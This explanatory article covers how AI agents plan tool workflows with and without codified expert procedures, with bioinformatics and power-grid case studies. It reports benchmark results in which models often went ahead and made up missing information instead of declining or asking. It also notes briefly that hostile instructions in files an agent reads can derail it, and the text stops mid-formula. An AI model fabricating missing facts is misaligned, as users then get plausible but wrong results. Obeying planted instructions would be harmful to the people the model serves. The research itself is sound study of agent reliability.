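# Grounding AI agents' plans in codified expert procedures

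## How agents plan and what a codified procedure adds

An AI agent is a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude) run in a loop, in which it proposes an action, receives the result and proposes the next action. Most actions are tool calls, in which the agent names a program or function and supplies its arguments. Engineers and scientists now give agents specialised work, such as simulating a power grid or diagnosing a cloud outage, where one step taken out of order can invalidate all the later ones. An agent can plan such work from general knowledge, meaning what the model learned in training plus a description of the tools. Alternatively, it can start from a codified procedure, which is a written, reusable account of how experts carry out a class of tasks, checked by people who know the field.

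The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s stored specialists' knowledge as if-then rules. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, points back to ACT-R and Soar, computer models of the mind that formalised memory for procedures decades ago. Language-model agents guided by standard operating procedures (SOPs), an organisation's official instructions for recurring tasks, are much newer. *SOPRAG* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes such work as recent, and its examples include SOP-Agent, Agent-S and Flow-of-Action, all from 2025.

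### The agent loop

Suppose a laboratory gives an agent a pH meter, which measures acidity. The meter gives reliable readings only after it has been calibrated against a solution of known acidity. The agent has four tools, *calibrate*, *load_sample*, *measure* and *write_report*, and a chemist asks it for the acidity of a river-water sample.

Ordinary code sends the model the chemist's request, the tool descriptions and a record of what has happened so far. The model writes a tool call. The code runs the call and adds the result, called the observation, to the record, and the whole package goes back to the model. This continues until the model writes a final answer. Badmus and Pandey (2026), in *PowerDAG*, a system for power-grid studies, write step *k* of the loop as

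aₖ ~ π( · | q, W, Hₖ, Σ)

Here q is the request, Hₖ is the record so far, Σ is the set of tool descriptions, and W is the set of any worked examples the system has put in the prompt. Given these inputs, the model π assigns a probability to each possible next action, and the system samples one, aₖ. When W is empty, the agent is planning from general knowledge.

Most comparisons in this field start from ReAct (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), an agent whose model writes "thoughts" between its actions. A thought doesn't affect the outside world, but it is added to the agent's record, where it can hold a plan or a note that a meter is still uncalibrated. With one or two worked examples in the prompt, ReAct beat systems trained on thousands of task instances by 34 percentage points on ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, and by 10 points on WebShop, a simulated online shop.

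Researchers dispute why ReAct did so well. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) varied the thoughts and the examples separately, and traced the performance to how closely the examples in the prompt resembled the task, not to the interleaved thoughts. If that is right, the original ReAct agent was already relying on something close to a procedure. Researchers now often use the name for the loop alone. For example, the ReAct baseline that Badmus and Pandey test has the tool descriptions but no worked examples.

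### Workflows as graphs

A workflow is the set of tool calls that completes a task and the order in which they must run. It is usually written as a directed acyclic graph. Each node is a tool call, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first call must finish before the second starts. "Acyclic" means that no chain of arrows leads back to its start, so no step has to wait for itself.

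In the pH task, arrows run from *calibrate* to *measure*, from *load_sample* to *measure*, and from *measure* to *write_report*. No arrow joins *calibrate* and *load_sample*, so the agent may do those two in either order. The four calls can be ordered in 24 ways, but only two follow the arrows.

The agent must also choose which tools to use, and the number of possible workflows grows quickly with the number of tools. Badmus and Pandey count six workflows for two tools, A and B, if the agent calls each at most once: nothing, A alone, B alone, both in no set order, A before B, and B before A. If B requires A, only three remain: nothing, A alone, and A before B. Counted the same way, four tools without rules allow 666 workflows.

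Many real procedures contain loops. *A Terminology for Scientific Workflow Systems* (Suter, Coleman and colleagues, 2025) gives a definition, agreed among developers of such systems, that explicitly allows for cycles, branches and people who step in midway. For example, a chemist whose calibration fails will calibrate again. The graph gives every call its own node, so two calibrations appear as two nodes in a row, and the record of a finished run never contains a loop, even though the written procedure can.

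An agent that measures before calibrating the meter may get no hint of its error, because the meter still returns a number and no error message. Unguided plans are prone to several kinds of mistake, including silent failures like this one. The loop of acting and observing offers little protection, because the agent chooses its next step based on what it observes, and this reading looks normal.

### What tool manuals leave out

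Philosophers distinguish knowing that something is the case from knowing how to do something. Gilbert Ryle denied in the 1940s that the second is a form of the first, and philosophers have disputed the question since. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* illustrates the difficulty with an instructor who points at a swimmer and tells a learner that this is a way the learner could swim too. The learner now knows a truth about how to swim but still can't swim. One reply, from Carlotta Pavese, is that someone who knows how to do a task represents it in parts they can already execute, much as a computer program breaks a job into basic operations.

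The reply is a good description of what an agent needs. "Make sure the meter is in good order" is true advice but matches no tool, whereas "Call *calibrate* with the pH 7 buffer" does match one. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review, makes a similar distinction between tools, which expose operations, and skills, which hold the way to carry out a class of tasks with those tools. The review divides this know-how into steps, rules of thumb for decisions, and constraints. For the pH meter, these might be the order of the calls, the advice to replace the electrode after two failed calibrations, and a ban on reporting any uncalibrated reading.

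A tool's manual rarely contains much of this, because it covers one tool and its writer cannot know what else the reader will connect to it. In an example Badmus and Pandey give from their own field, neither the documentation for GridLAB-D, a grid simulator, nor the guides to a utility's smart-meter database explain how to turn the meter readings into loads on the simulated network while keeping later simulations consistent.

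*In-N-Out* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2025) tested whether models can work out from documentation how functions connect, using functions from real and simulated online services. Two experienced developers marked where an output of one function could sensibly serve as an input of another. In AppWorld, the larger collection, such links made up 1.7% of nearly two million possible pairs. Models were then given the documentation for two functions and asked whether a given pair of parameters had a strong link, a weak one or none. Guessing would score 33%. GPT-4.1 scored 47.7% on AppWorld and 70.0% on the smaller collection.

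Adding predicted links to the tool descriptions raised the success rate of an agent built on GPT-4o from 50% to 60% on airline customer-service tasks, but only from 60.9% to 62.6% on retail ones. There were just 50 airline tasks, so the larger gain amounts to five tasks. In one case, the agent needed a passenger's date of birth for a booking and, not having it, entered the flight's departure date. Once the documentation specified which function supplied birth dates, the agent called that function first. GPT-4o is far behind the models of late 2026, which may well infer more of the links unaided. However, some of what an expert knows, such as a local convention for naming feeders, isn't written in any manual.

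### The forms a procedure takes

The SOP is the form of codified procedure most organisations already have, but people write SOPs for colleagues, who can fill in the gaps. "Calibrate, then measure" is enough for a chemist who knows which buffer to use and how long to wait. *Separation of Skilling Context for Standard Operating Procedure-based Agents* (2026), from IBM Japan, describes a method that stores the missing detail separately and supplies it when a model turns an SOP into something an agent can run. On eight workflows, this raised the functional-equivalence rate of the results from 12% to 58%. Although the sample is small, the size of the increase suggests that an SOP can work well for staff but poorly for agents.

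An exemplar is more specific. It pairs a stored request ("find the acidity of tap-water sample 12") with the expert-verified workflow that answers it, including the arguments, and the agent adapts that workflow to the new request. A workflow template keeps the structure but leaves the particulars blank. Suter and colleagues describe the same trade-off in workflow descriptions, where abstract ones are easier to reuse but concrete ones can run without changes. Templates resemble the older hierarchical task network, which splits a task into subtasks until only basic actions remain.

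A skill is a folder of instructions that may also hold scripts and examples. Anthropic introduced the format in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) and made it an open standard in December 2025. The agent starts with only the name and a short description of each installed skill in its prompt. If a description seems to fit the task, the agent reads the main instruction file, then opens other files only when it needs them. A skill for measuring pH might keep electrode cleaning instructions in a separate file that the agent rarely opens. It might also include a tested script for the calibration arithmetic, which the agent can run without reading the code.

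### Retrieval

A laboratory with hundreds of procedures has to get the right one in front of the model. In the simplest method a program called an embedding model converts each stored text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. It converts the new request in the same way. The system then compares directions by cosine similarity,

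cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it comes to 24/25, or 0.96. Real embeddings work identically with hundreds or thousands of numbers. The system ranks the stored texts by similarity to the request and copies the top *k* into the prompt, where *k* is a number somebody fixed in advance.

Chatbots use the same retrieval method to look up facts, but it suits procedures less well. A paragraph about calibration can be enough to answer a question about calibration, but an agent that receives step 4 without steps 1 to 3 will struggle to carry out the procedure. Similarly worded requests can also require different work. For example, requests to measure the acidity of water and of soil sound alike, but soil needs preparation that water does not. Badmus and Pandey raise both problems with using a fixed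 *k* and text similarity, and their adaptive retrieval is one way to address them.

### Three degrees of force

A procedure that has reached the agent may still bind it loosely or tightly.

The loosest way to give an agent a procedure is to put it in the prompt as text. An agent told to "calibrate before measuring" will probably do so. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026), a guide to the company's coding agent, says the model follows written instructions most of the time but can fail to in a long session, in an ambiguous situation, or when a file it reads contains hostile instructions. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) attributes this to sampling. The model draws each next step from a probability distribution, and a written instruction changes the probabilities without ruling out the alternatives. The chance of breaking at least one rule also grows with the number of rules. If an agent obeyed each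 of twenty rules 98% of the time, independently, it would obey all twenty in about two runs out of three.

A tighter arrangement gives the agent a plan structure to fill in. For example, a program runs *calibrate*, *load_sample*, *measure* and *write_report* in that order, and the model decides what the program leaves open: which buffer to use, which sample to load, and whether the reading looks plausible. *LLM-as-Code* recommends this division of labour. *RunAgent* (2026) describes a looser version, in which the plan is written in ordinary language with a few reserved keywords that an interpreter, rather than the model, detects and carries out. The structure can also include choices, as in the workflows described in *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (Alnasir, 2026), where a model's output selects from a bounded set of next steps while the rest of the control structure stays fixed.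 A fixed structure prevents the agent from forgetting to calibrate, but it may not accommodate a request that its designer did not foresee.

The strictest form leaves the planning to the agent but checks prerequisites before each tool call. In Badmus and Pandey's version, each rule lists the tools that must already have run. For *measure*, the list would be *calibrate* and *load_sample*. If either hasn't run, the code blocks the call regardless of the model's confidence, changes nothing, and returns instructions on what to do first.

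Such a check is only as good as its rule. As Badmus and Pandey define theirs, it compares tool names, so in a laboratory with two meters, calibrating one would unlock the other. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, use a richer language, linear temporal logic, in which the rule for a meter *x* reads

¬measure(x) W calibrated(x)

or "no measuring with x until x has been calibrated". The W stands for "weak until", which also covers runs where calibration never happens: the ban then lasts to the end. Each meter gets its own copy of the rule. But an agent could satisfy it by doing nothing at all, and one that meets only refusals may keep trying the same blocked call. Anand and colleagues therefore add obligations, such as a successful measurement before the run ends, and have the system suggest a permitted call that makes progress.

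A system can apply the same written procedure more or less strictly. *PolicyGuide* (2026) describes its workflow graph to the model as a hard gate. In the reported setting, however, the system stops the first unauthorised change after a user's message, explains the problem, and lets the agent retry immediately.

### Why not train the procedure in?

Fine-tuning trains a model further on examples from the field, changing its weights instead of its prompt. Yao and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 3,000 successful ReAct runs, and it outperformed every prompting method they tried on a model nearly eight times its size.

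Badmus and Pandey argue that fine-tuning suits multi-step analyses poorly because it needs large specialised datasets and must be repeated whenever a tool or its interface changes. The function-linking experiment by Lee and colleagues suggests that fine-tuning helps less when the tools are unfamiliar. Training a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, on other AppWorld examples raised its AppWorld score from 41.3% to 93.0%. Training it on the other collection instead raised the score to only 52.3%. The second training set was also about a twentieth of the size, so unfamiliar tools may not account for the whole difference.

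With a written procedure, a chemist who buys a new meter can edit a line, and a colleague can read that line and object to it. Fine-tuning allows neither. It also can't guarantee that the agent won't measure too early, as a check in code can, because a fine-tuned model still samples its next action from a probability distribution.

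## Mistakes in workflows planned from general knowledge

Bioinformatics, the computer analysis of DNA and other biological data, is a good field for studying unguided planning because its experts publish reference workflows that anyone can compare with a model's attempt. Many of these workflows run on Galaxy, where a biologist connects tools on a web page, or Nextflow, where a programmer writes a script that connects ready-made modules. Galaxy has a public collection of step-by-step tutorials, and Nextflow has nf-core, a library of pipelines that its users review and test.

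Early results were poor. In *Large Language Models to the Rescue* (2023), researchers asked ChatGPT to replace one tool with another in existing workflow scripts. None of the four new scripts was entirely correct. An expert could run only one without changes, and it was missing a quality-control step that trims spurious runs of the letter G from the DNA data. ChatGPT wrongly said that the new tool couldn't do this trimming.

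### Ten bioinformatics workflows

In *From Prompt to Pipeline*, Alam and Roy (2025) tested three models from 2024 and 2025 (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) on ten tasks, five for each system. They began with a plain request. If the answer fell short, they tried a prompt that told the model to act as an expert, and then one that led it through the reasoning.

Some plans worked at the first request. One Galaxy task asks which coding section of a gene on human chromosome 22 contains the most single-letter DNA variants. Workflows that Alam and Roy built from the models' steps found the same section as the tutorial, with 27 variants, even though GPT-4o had picked different tools. On a Nextflow task about DNA methylation (chemical marks on DNA), however, GPT-4o listed modules that don't exist, *fastqc_raw* and *trim_reads*, and gave real module names only after a second prompt told it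 to use official ones.

In another case, GPT-4o's plan for linking genes to regions of interest in the mouse genome omitted a conversion of chromosome labels. A second prompt, which cast the model as a workflow developer, again produced a correct plan. But that prompt also explained how chromosomes were numbered in the file, which probably helped more than the role did.

Balis, Orzechowski and colleagues (2026) describe the outcome of this test differently in *From Research Question to Scientific Workflow*. They write that GPT-4o reached 93% structural accuracy on Galaxy workflows when given worked examples, but that no workflow ran without manual correction. Alam and Roy report neither result. None of their three prompt styles included worked examples, and they did not score the workflows by percentage. They also found that several workflows gave the right answer. Balis and colleagues list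 Alam and Roy's paper under a different subtitle, so the figures they give may come from another text.

Still, the conditions favoured the models. The tasks came from public tutorials, the models answered background questions about each task beforehand, and people with years of experience assembled the Galaxy workflows. Such people can fill gaps without noticing. For example, GPT-4o's advice to split a list of genes by DNA strand left out which column of the file held the strand, which an agent working alone would have had to find out.

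### Stricter tests

Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-based bioinformatic pipeline generation for a multi-step metaviral workflow*, tested four versions of ChatGPT, up to ChatGPT-5, on a pipeline that cleans DNA reads from a mixture of viruses, assembles them into genomes, checks the assembly and identifies the viruses. They ran the models' commands and counted the whole pipeline as a failure if any step failed. All four versions failed often when the request was a single paragraph of ordinary prose. A structured prompt that listed each task with its inputs, outputs, tools and example commands raised the success rate significantly, most of all for ChatGPT-5. This prompt resembled a laboratory protocol, so the comparison is close to one between planning with and without a codified procedure.

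Rajesh, Blumberg and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of LLMs on basic bioinformatics tasks requiring multi-step reasoning*, tested newer models on smaller problems: 104 exercises from the teaching site Rosalind, each with one exact answer. GPT-5.2 solved 80 (77%), while GPT-4o solved about half. The paper gives two conflicting scores for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 55% and 77%. Every model failed the same ten exercises, five of which involved comparing DNA or protein sequences.

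Giving the models passages from an introductory textbook didn't help, and GPT-4o's score fell from 50% to 46%. But Ma and colleagues found that a tool's own documentation improved the commands models wrote, especially for recent tools. This is probably because documentation contains the exact arguments a command needs, while a beginners' textbook mostly explains concepts the models already know.

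### Two ways to classify the mistakes

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Reliable Scientific Visualization Pipeline Construction with Structure-Aware Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*, classified mistakes by how hard they were to repair. They asked models to write web pages that draw simulation data with vtk.js, a programming library for 3D scientific graphics. People then corrected the code, and the researchers counted the lines added and deleted. They found four types of error, listed here from easiest to hardest to fix:

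- **Module errors:** the code omits a component it needs, loads one from the wrong package or gives a wrong path.
- **Missing parameters:** the code calls the right component but leaves out a setting that this or a later step requires.
- **Invented functions:** the code calls a function that doesn't exist, or passes it the wrong type of input.
- **Wrong strategy:** the code takes an unsuitable approach to the whole task, and someone has to rewrite most of it.

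Examples helped with all of this, and sometimes mattered more than the size of the model. ChatGPT-4o left essential stages out of a page that draws a simple shape. After the researchers corrected the page and put it in the prompt, Qwen3-8B, a far smaller model, drew a different shape correctly on its first attempt. With examples from a library of 30, GPT-5 often needed no corrections on three of the four main tasks. The line counts are a rough measure, because changing one line counts as two edits and changes to comments are counted too.

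*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classifies mistakes in plans instead of code. It tests 12 models on 4,209 tasks from 22 fields. Depending on the task, the model either writes a whole plan before acting or sees a partly finished run and chooses the next one to three actions. Another language model marks the answers, accepting any workable route, and checks for six kinds of error: misunderstanding the goal, stopping early or leaving out part of the task, breaking a stated constraint, faulty logic (including steps in an impossible order or with missing prerequisites), misusing a tool, and making up facts or results.

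The two lists only partly overlap. The benchmark supplies a fixed set of tools, so it has no separate category for invented functions, which are common in free-form code. Zhao and colleagues have no separate category for steps in the wrong order or for stopping early. Neither list has a clear category for running a correct analysis and then misinterpreting the result.

The table shows Sun and colleagues' results for the six proprietary models and for two of the six open models, the ones that did best and worst on whole plans. The last two columns cover impossible tasks, which the model should have refused.

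| Model | Whole plan correct | Next actions correct | Refused when information was missing | Refused when a necessary tool was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.5% | 77.4% | 40% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.3% | 80.1% | 43% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.1% | 77.3% | 19% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.0% | 69.2% | 65% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5% | 66.6% | 56% | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 19.5% | 57.6% | 39% | 30% |
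| Qwen3-VL-32B | 22.5% | 59.9% | 31% | 29% |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 8.4% | 38.8% | 35% | 18% |

All 12 models did worse on whole plans than on choosing only the next actions, and the gap was much wider for the weaker models. GPT-5's most common error in whole plans was breaking a constraint, which it did in 16.4% of them. When it chose only the next actions, its most common error was faulty logic, at 16.3%.

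Models also planned worse when they were given irrelevant tools that resembled the useful ones. When Sun and colleagues added two to ten such tools, GPT-5's score on whole plans fell from 77.3% to 55.4%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell by only about seven points. Galaxy's repository holds more than 10,500 tools, so an agent that plans there from general knowledge has far more tools that could confuse it.

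The list of errors was also useful for repairing plans. InternVL3.5-241B, the largest open model in its family, scored 22% on a set of whole plans, 43% after revising them in response to a critic's comments, and 60% when the critic used the six error categories. But when the same model used the categories to review its own choices of next action, its score fell from 79% to 72%.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and Sun and colleagues warn that their tasks may under-represent specialised fields such as biomedicine. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how often a current agent would fail in a laboratory.

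### Examples from specialised work

The simplest mistake is to choose the wrong tool. When Alam and Roy asked for a Galaxy workflow to label the features of a bacterial genome, GPT-4o recommended ISMapper to find mobile pieces of DNA and Trackster to display the results. Neither was available in Galaxy, so Alam and Roy couldn't build the workflow. GPT-4o recommended more unavailable tools when they prompted it twice more. Gemini's first answer used only tools that Galaxy had.

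Mistakes in the order of steps often involve a step that depends on a number nobody has measured yet. The system Balis and colleagues built divides a search for genetic variants into parallel jobs, and the right number of jobs depends on the amount of data. Before downloading anything, it proposed 66 jobs for the gene HBB. The data turned out to have 136 rows, which needed only one job. The system plans again after measuring, so the first estimate did no harm, but an agent that kept to it would have wasted computing time. In other fields, the wrong order gives wrong answers. For instance, an agent that changes a simulated power grid and reads the voltages before solving the network again gets the old voltages.

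Some parameter errors are omissions. One of the visualisation tasks uses a simulation of air flowing through a compressor and asks for a slice coloured by pressure, so the code has to set vtk.js to use the pressure values. Zhao and colleagues found that models sometimes left out this kind of setting, which led to either a page that didn't run or an incorrect picture.

Without examples, GPT-5 chose the wrong method for drawing streamlines, the paths that particles would follow in a flow. It tended to write the calculation from scratch instead of using the vtk.js library's component for it, and its long, unstable code didn't run. Correcting individual lines is little use, because the whole calculation needs to be replaced with a call to that component.

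Finally, an agent can misread a correct result. In the mouse task, the tutorial's workflow counts the genes that overlap the regions of interest on each chromosome, and chromosome 11 has the most, at 2,164. Alam and Roy take this as a sign of "notable regulatory significance". But a chromosome with more genes will tend to have more overlaps even if the regions are scattered at random, so the count alone can't support that reading. It has to be compared with the number of genes on each chromosome. A model could make the same mistake as these researchers, and agents that run flow simulations misread their results in similar ways.

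### Why silent failures are the hardest to catch

The same mouse task shows how a silent failure arises. The chromosomes are labeled 1 to 21 in the regions file, but chr1 to chr19, chrX and chrY in the gene file. The overlap tool compares labels as text, so "1" never matches "chr1" and the genes don't line up with the regions. An empty result would make the error easier to notice.

If the agent notices this and adds "chr" to every number, chromosomes 1 to 19 will match. But in this file 20 means X and 21 means Y, so "chr20" and "chr21" match nothing, and every gene on the sex chromosomes is missing from the results. The workflow still finishes normally and produces a long, plausible list. Chromosome 11 still comes first with 2,164 genes, because its count doesn't depend on X or Y. Someone who checked only that figure against the tutorial would conclude that the workflow was correct.

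A crash, by contrast, produces an error message that usually points to the faulty line. *ChatVis* (2025) describes an agent that uses these messages to fix the scripts it writes for ParaView, a visualisation program. If a script fails, the agent sends the error message to the model, runs the corrected script, and repeats this until no errors remain. This is worthwhile because crashes are common. In *AstroVisBench* (2025), a test of astronomy code, about 43% of what the models wrote failed to run. But the repair loop stops as soon as a script runs, even if its analysis is wrong.

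Repairing crashes can increase the number of wrong results that reach the user. Suppose 40 of 100 scripts crash, and 12 of the 60 that run give wrong results without raising an error. If the loop repairs all 40 crashes and one in five of the repaired scripts also gives a wrong result, the user receives 20 wrong results instead of 12.

*Domain-Grounded Tool Orchestration for LLM-Guided Scientific Analysis* (2026) argues that validating a 40-line script takes the same expertise the user lacked when asking for it. In a test, researchers can check results against known answers. Ma and colleagues generated their DNA reads from 12 known viral genomes, so they could check the results at several points. But researchers seldom know in advance which viruses a real water or gut sample contains.

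### What better models can fix

Many of these mistakes are becoming rarer. In the Agent Planning Benchmark, faulty logic appeared in 36.4% of GPT-4o's whole plans and 6.3% of GPT-5's. Some of this faulty logic has little to do with missing specialist knowledge, since models also fail on formal planning puzzles when the prompt gives all the rules. Invented function names should become rarer too, because the real names are in public documentation that a model can learn in training or look up.

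Local conventions are harder for models to get right. Balis and colleagues tested how well models turn a request, such as a comparison of European and African populations, into the settings for a genetics workflow. The workflow needs the codes EUR and AFR for these populations, and exact coordinates for any region of the genome. The researchers wrote 150 requests and ran each with and without five short documents containing such codes, coordinates and advice. Claude Opus 4.6 got every setting right for 44% of requests without the documents and 83% with them. GPT-5.4 improved from 39% to 80%. Most of the gain came from the two documents that list population codes and coordinates.

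The contrast was largest when the request named only a disease or research topic and the model had to work out which genes to examine. On these requests, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 10% to 87% and GPT-5.4 from 0% to 63%. However, answers had to match exact coordinates, so a model scored nothing if it chose slightly different boundaries for a region, even if another laboratory might accept them. Much of the gain therefore shows that the models can look up this project's conventions, not that they understood genetics better.

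These codes and coordinates are public, and a future model might memorise them. It would still have to find out which ones a given laboratory uses, because coordinates change from one version of the human reference genome to the next. An agent can discover some conventions by looking at the data. It could open the mouse file and detect that the numbers 20 and 21 are too high, because mice have only 19 chromosomes besides X and Y. In Alam and Roy's test, DeepSeek-V3 pointed out, without a hint, that the labels needed converting. But the data may not reveal other conventions, such as a utility's own way of naming its power lines.

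An agent that lacks such a convention could stop and ask, but the models that Sun and colleagues tested often did not. GPT-5 refused only 40% of the tasks that lacked necessary information, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused only 19%. Models that went ahead often made up the missing information.

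## Expert workflows and prerequisite checks in power-grid studies

A distribution grid carries electricity the last few miles from a substation to homes and businesses. Engineers usually study it one feeder at a time, meaning one line out of the substation and everything connected to it. The basic calculation, called power flow, uses the network and its loads to find the voltage at every bus, or connection point. Ten language models answering grid questions from memory averaged only 39.35% correct in *PS-HalluBench* (2026). An agent can leave the arithmetic to a simulator, but it can still use the simulator wrongly.

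To find the voltages on a feeder at ten o'clock on a particular morning, an agent has to load the network, set the loads for that time, and run the solver. If it runs the solver before updating the loads, it still gets a success message and a full set of voltages, but they are for the wrong loads. Badmus and Pandey built PowerDAG to prevent this kind of silent failure. Their system copies relevant expert workflows into the agent's prompt and uses ordinary code to check the prerequisites of each tool call before the call runs.

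### One expert workflow, step by step

Badmus, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *PowerChain*, the predecessor of PowerDAG, print one correct workflow in full. The request concerns the South Hero feeder in Vermont at 10:00 on March 22, 2025. It asks whether the power-flow equations have a solution under those conditions, and which buses violate their voltage limits. The workflow has nine calls, which share two stores named *data* and *model*:

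1. *fetch_AMI* gets the smart-meter readings for that time and puts them in *data*.
2. *load_solar* estimates what the solar panels were producing, from the time and the coordinates.
3. *load_network* loads the feeder's lines and equipment.
4. *init_model* builds an optimisation model from *data* and puts it in *model*.
5. *add_constraints* adds the conditions the solution must satisfy.
6. *add_objective* sets the quantity to minimise.
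7. *solve_model* runs the solver.
8. *update_voltages* copies the solved voltages from *model* back into *data*.
9. *check_voltage_violations* compares the voltages in *data* with their limits.

Step 8 looks minor, and an agent could easily leave it out. An agent that went straight from step 7 to step 9 would probably check old voltages and return a plausible list of violations, because *data* can contain voltages before any solver runs. Another request in the same benchmark, for example, asks for a plot of the input voltages "without running any analysis".

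Choosing the arguments also takes expert knowledge. The request names a feeder, but *load_solar* needs a latitude and longitude. Steps 5 and 6 both take the setting *dhc_L1*. DHC normally stands for dynamic hosting capacity, a different study that estimates how much solar generation a feeder can accept. Either the two studies share a setting or the printed example has the wrong label. In both cases, an agent could hardly guess the setting from the request. L1 means that the solver minimises a sum of absolute values, which tends to concentrate the corrections at a few buses, whereas L2 uses squares and spreads them out. One of the harder test requests asks for a "sparse curtailment strategy" (cutting solar output at only a few sites), and the agent has to know that this calls for L1.

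An agent given this request and workflow as an example could reuse all nine steps for the same request on another feeder and date, changing little besides the place and time.

### What PowerChain found

PowerChain was a first attempt to use such pairs. Three experts worked on each of 40 tasks. If the first two wrote different workflows, they clarified the request and revised their answers, and the third compared the results. The researchers put ten of the finished pairs in the prompt and tested agents on the other 30 tasks, with 21 tools and five runs per task. A run passed if it produced the same numerical result as the expert's workflow.

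The table gives the pass rates for GPT-5. In the first column of results, the agent saw only the tools' names and arguments.

| Task difficulty | Names only | Tool descriptions | Descriptions and research papers | Descriptions and ten exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 84% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Medium | 20% | 82% | 72% | 98% |
| Hard | 10% | 62% | 40% | 80% |
| All | 38% | 81% | 71% | 93% |

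Badmus and colleagues report an improvement of up to about 144%, which matches GPT-5's rise from 38% to 93%. The baseline for that comparison is an agent without tool descriptions, which few engineers would deploy. Once GPT-5 had the descriptions, exemplars added 12 percentage points overall and 18 on the hard tasks. Other models gained more. On hard tasks, GPT-4o rose from 30% to 66% and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from 18% to 76%.

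Retrieving passages from the research papers that introduced the tools' methods barely helped, and GPT-5 scored ten points lower with them. A paper on hosting capacity explains the equations, but it's unlikely to mention that someone must copy the voltages back before checking them. The introductory textbook in Rajesh and colleagues' bioinformatics tests helped just as little.

PowerChain had two weaknesses that led to the next system. One was that its accuracy depended on how many exemplars were in the prompt. The researchers enlarged the tool set to 65 and the archive to 100 pairs, only ten of which were relevant to the test tasks. They then ranked the pairs by similarity to the request and put the top *X* in the prompt. Accuracy rose until *X* was about eight to ten and declined after that. With all 100 pairs, GPT-5 used about 206,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write)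 per successful run, compared with 51,000 with the top five, and its pass rate was about the same. So the best *X* is close to the number of relevant pairs, which nobody knows in advance for a new request.

The other weakness was how PowerChain verified its work. It ran a proposed workflow, sent any error messages back to the model, and repeated this until no tool reported an error. A workflow that checks the old voltages produces no error message, so PowerChain would accept it.

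### Choosing how many exemplars to show

PowerDAG's retrieval has two stages. It first ranks the archived requests by cosine similarity to the new one, as PowerChain did, but it looks for a natural break in the scores instead of taking a fixed number. With *N* scores sorted from highest to lowest, it tries each possible cutoff *m*, fits one straight line to the first *m* scores and another to the rest, and computes

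E(m) = (m/N) · Φ(1, m) + ((N − m)/N) · Φ(m + 1, N)

Here Φ(a, b) is the root-mean-square error of the best-fit straight line through scores *a* to *b*. The fractions weight each line's error by the number of scores it covers. PowerDAG chooses the *m* that minimizes E(m).

For example, if the eight scores are 0.90, 0.88, 0.86, 0.60, 0.59, 0.58, 0.57 and 0.56, a cutoff of three puts the first three on one line and the last five on another, so E(3) is zero. A cutoff of two groups 0.86 with the low scores, which no line then fits well, so E(2) is about 0.053. A cutoff of four gives 0.033. The system therefore forwards three candidates.

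The formula works well when the relevant exemplars score clearly higher than the others. If the scores decline steadily, a single line fits them all, so every cutoff gives almost the same error and the choice is nearly arbitrary. The method considers only cutoffs from 2 to N − 2, so it keeps at least two candidates even if nothing in the archive is relevant.

In the second stage, a language model receives the new request and the candidates, each with its stored request and tool calls, and returns the ones to keep. The tool calls help it tell apart requests that sound alike. For example, "plot the voltages for the Glover network after an infeasibility analysis" needs a solver, but "plot the voltages for the Glover network" doesn't. The model is instructed to exclude a candidate only if it is clearly unrelated, so this stage favours keeping too many candidates over losing a useful one.

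### The prerequisite rule

An exemplar in the prompt is still only advice. PowerDAG's second mechanism, the supervisor, is ordinary code between the model and the tools.

Badmus and Pandey divide the tools into those that change the state of the study (write tools) and those that only look at it (read tools). Only write tools can be prerequisites. If the agent proposes tool nₖ at step *k*, the supervisor computes

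vₖ = 1 if R(nₖ) ⊈ Dₖ, and 0 otherwise

where R(nₖ) is the set of required tools and Dₖ is the set of tools that have already run. Suppose the rule for *check_voltage_violations* requires *solve_model* and *update_voltages*, and the agent has run only the first. The required set isn't contained in the completed set, so v is 1. The supervisor blocks the call and names the missing tool. A tool without a rule runs unchecked.

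Badmus and Pandey mine candidates for these rules from expert traces, the recorded calls of expert workflows, and then verify them. If *update_voltages* comes before *check_voltage_violations* in every trace that has both, it may be a prerequisite, or experts may just call it first out of habit. In the South Hero workflow, for example, *fetch_AMI* comes before *load_network*, but a program can presumably load a map of the lines without the meter readings. Someone who knows the tools has to separate prerequisites from habits, or the supervisor will enforce both.

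Some prerequisites also depend on the request. For example, most plotting requests need a solved network, but an engineer may want to plot the input voltages without any analysis. In the first published version of PowerDAG, the supervisor therefore blocks a call only once, with a message instructing the agent to run the missing tool first or, if the request doesn't need it, repeat the original call. Allowing the repeated call avoids endless refusals, but it means the check only makes the agent reconsider and can't guarantee the order of the steps.

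The definition also fails to catch outdated results, because Dₖ only grows and a tool that has run once counts as done for the rest of the session. Suppose a user asks the agent to compare the voltages at 10:00 and 18:00. The agent solves the morning case, copies the voltages and checks them. It then loads the evening readings and solves again, but doesn't copy the new voltages. Because *update_voltages* is already in the completed set, the supervisor allows the check, and the agent reports the morning's violations as the evening's. A stricter version would remove a tool from the set whenever a later call makes its result out of date.

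### Counting the workflows a rule removes

Badmus and Pandey also have a mathematical argument for the rules, the count in which a single rule cuts the six possible workflows for two tools to three. For *n* tools without rules, the number of workflows is

W(n) = Σ C(n, k) · d(k), for k from 0 to n

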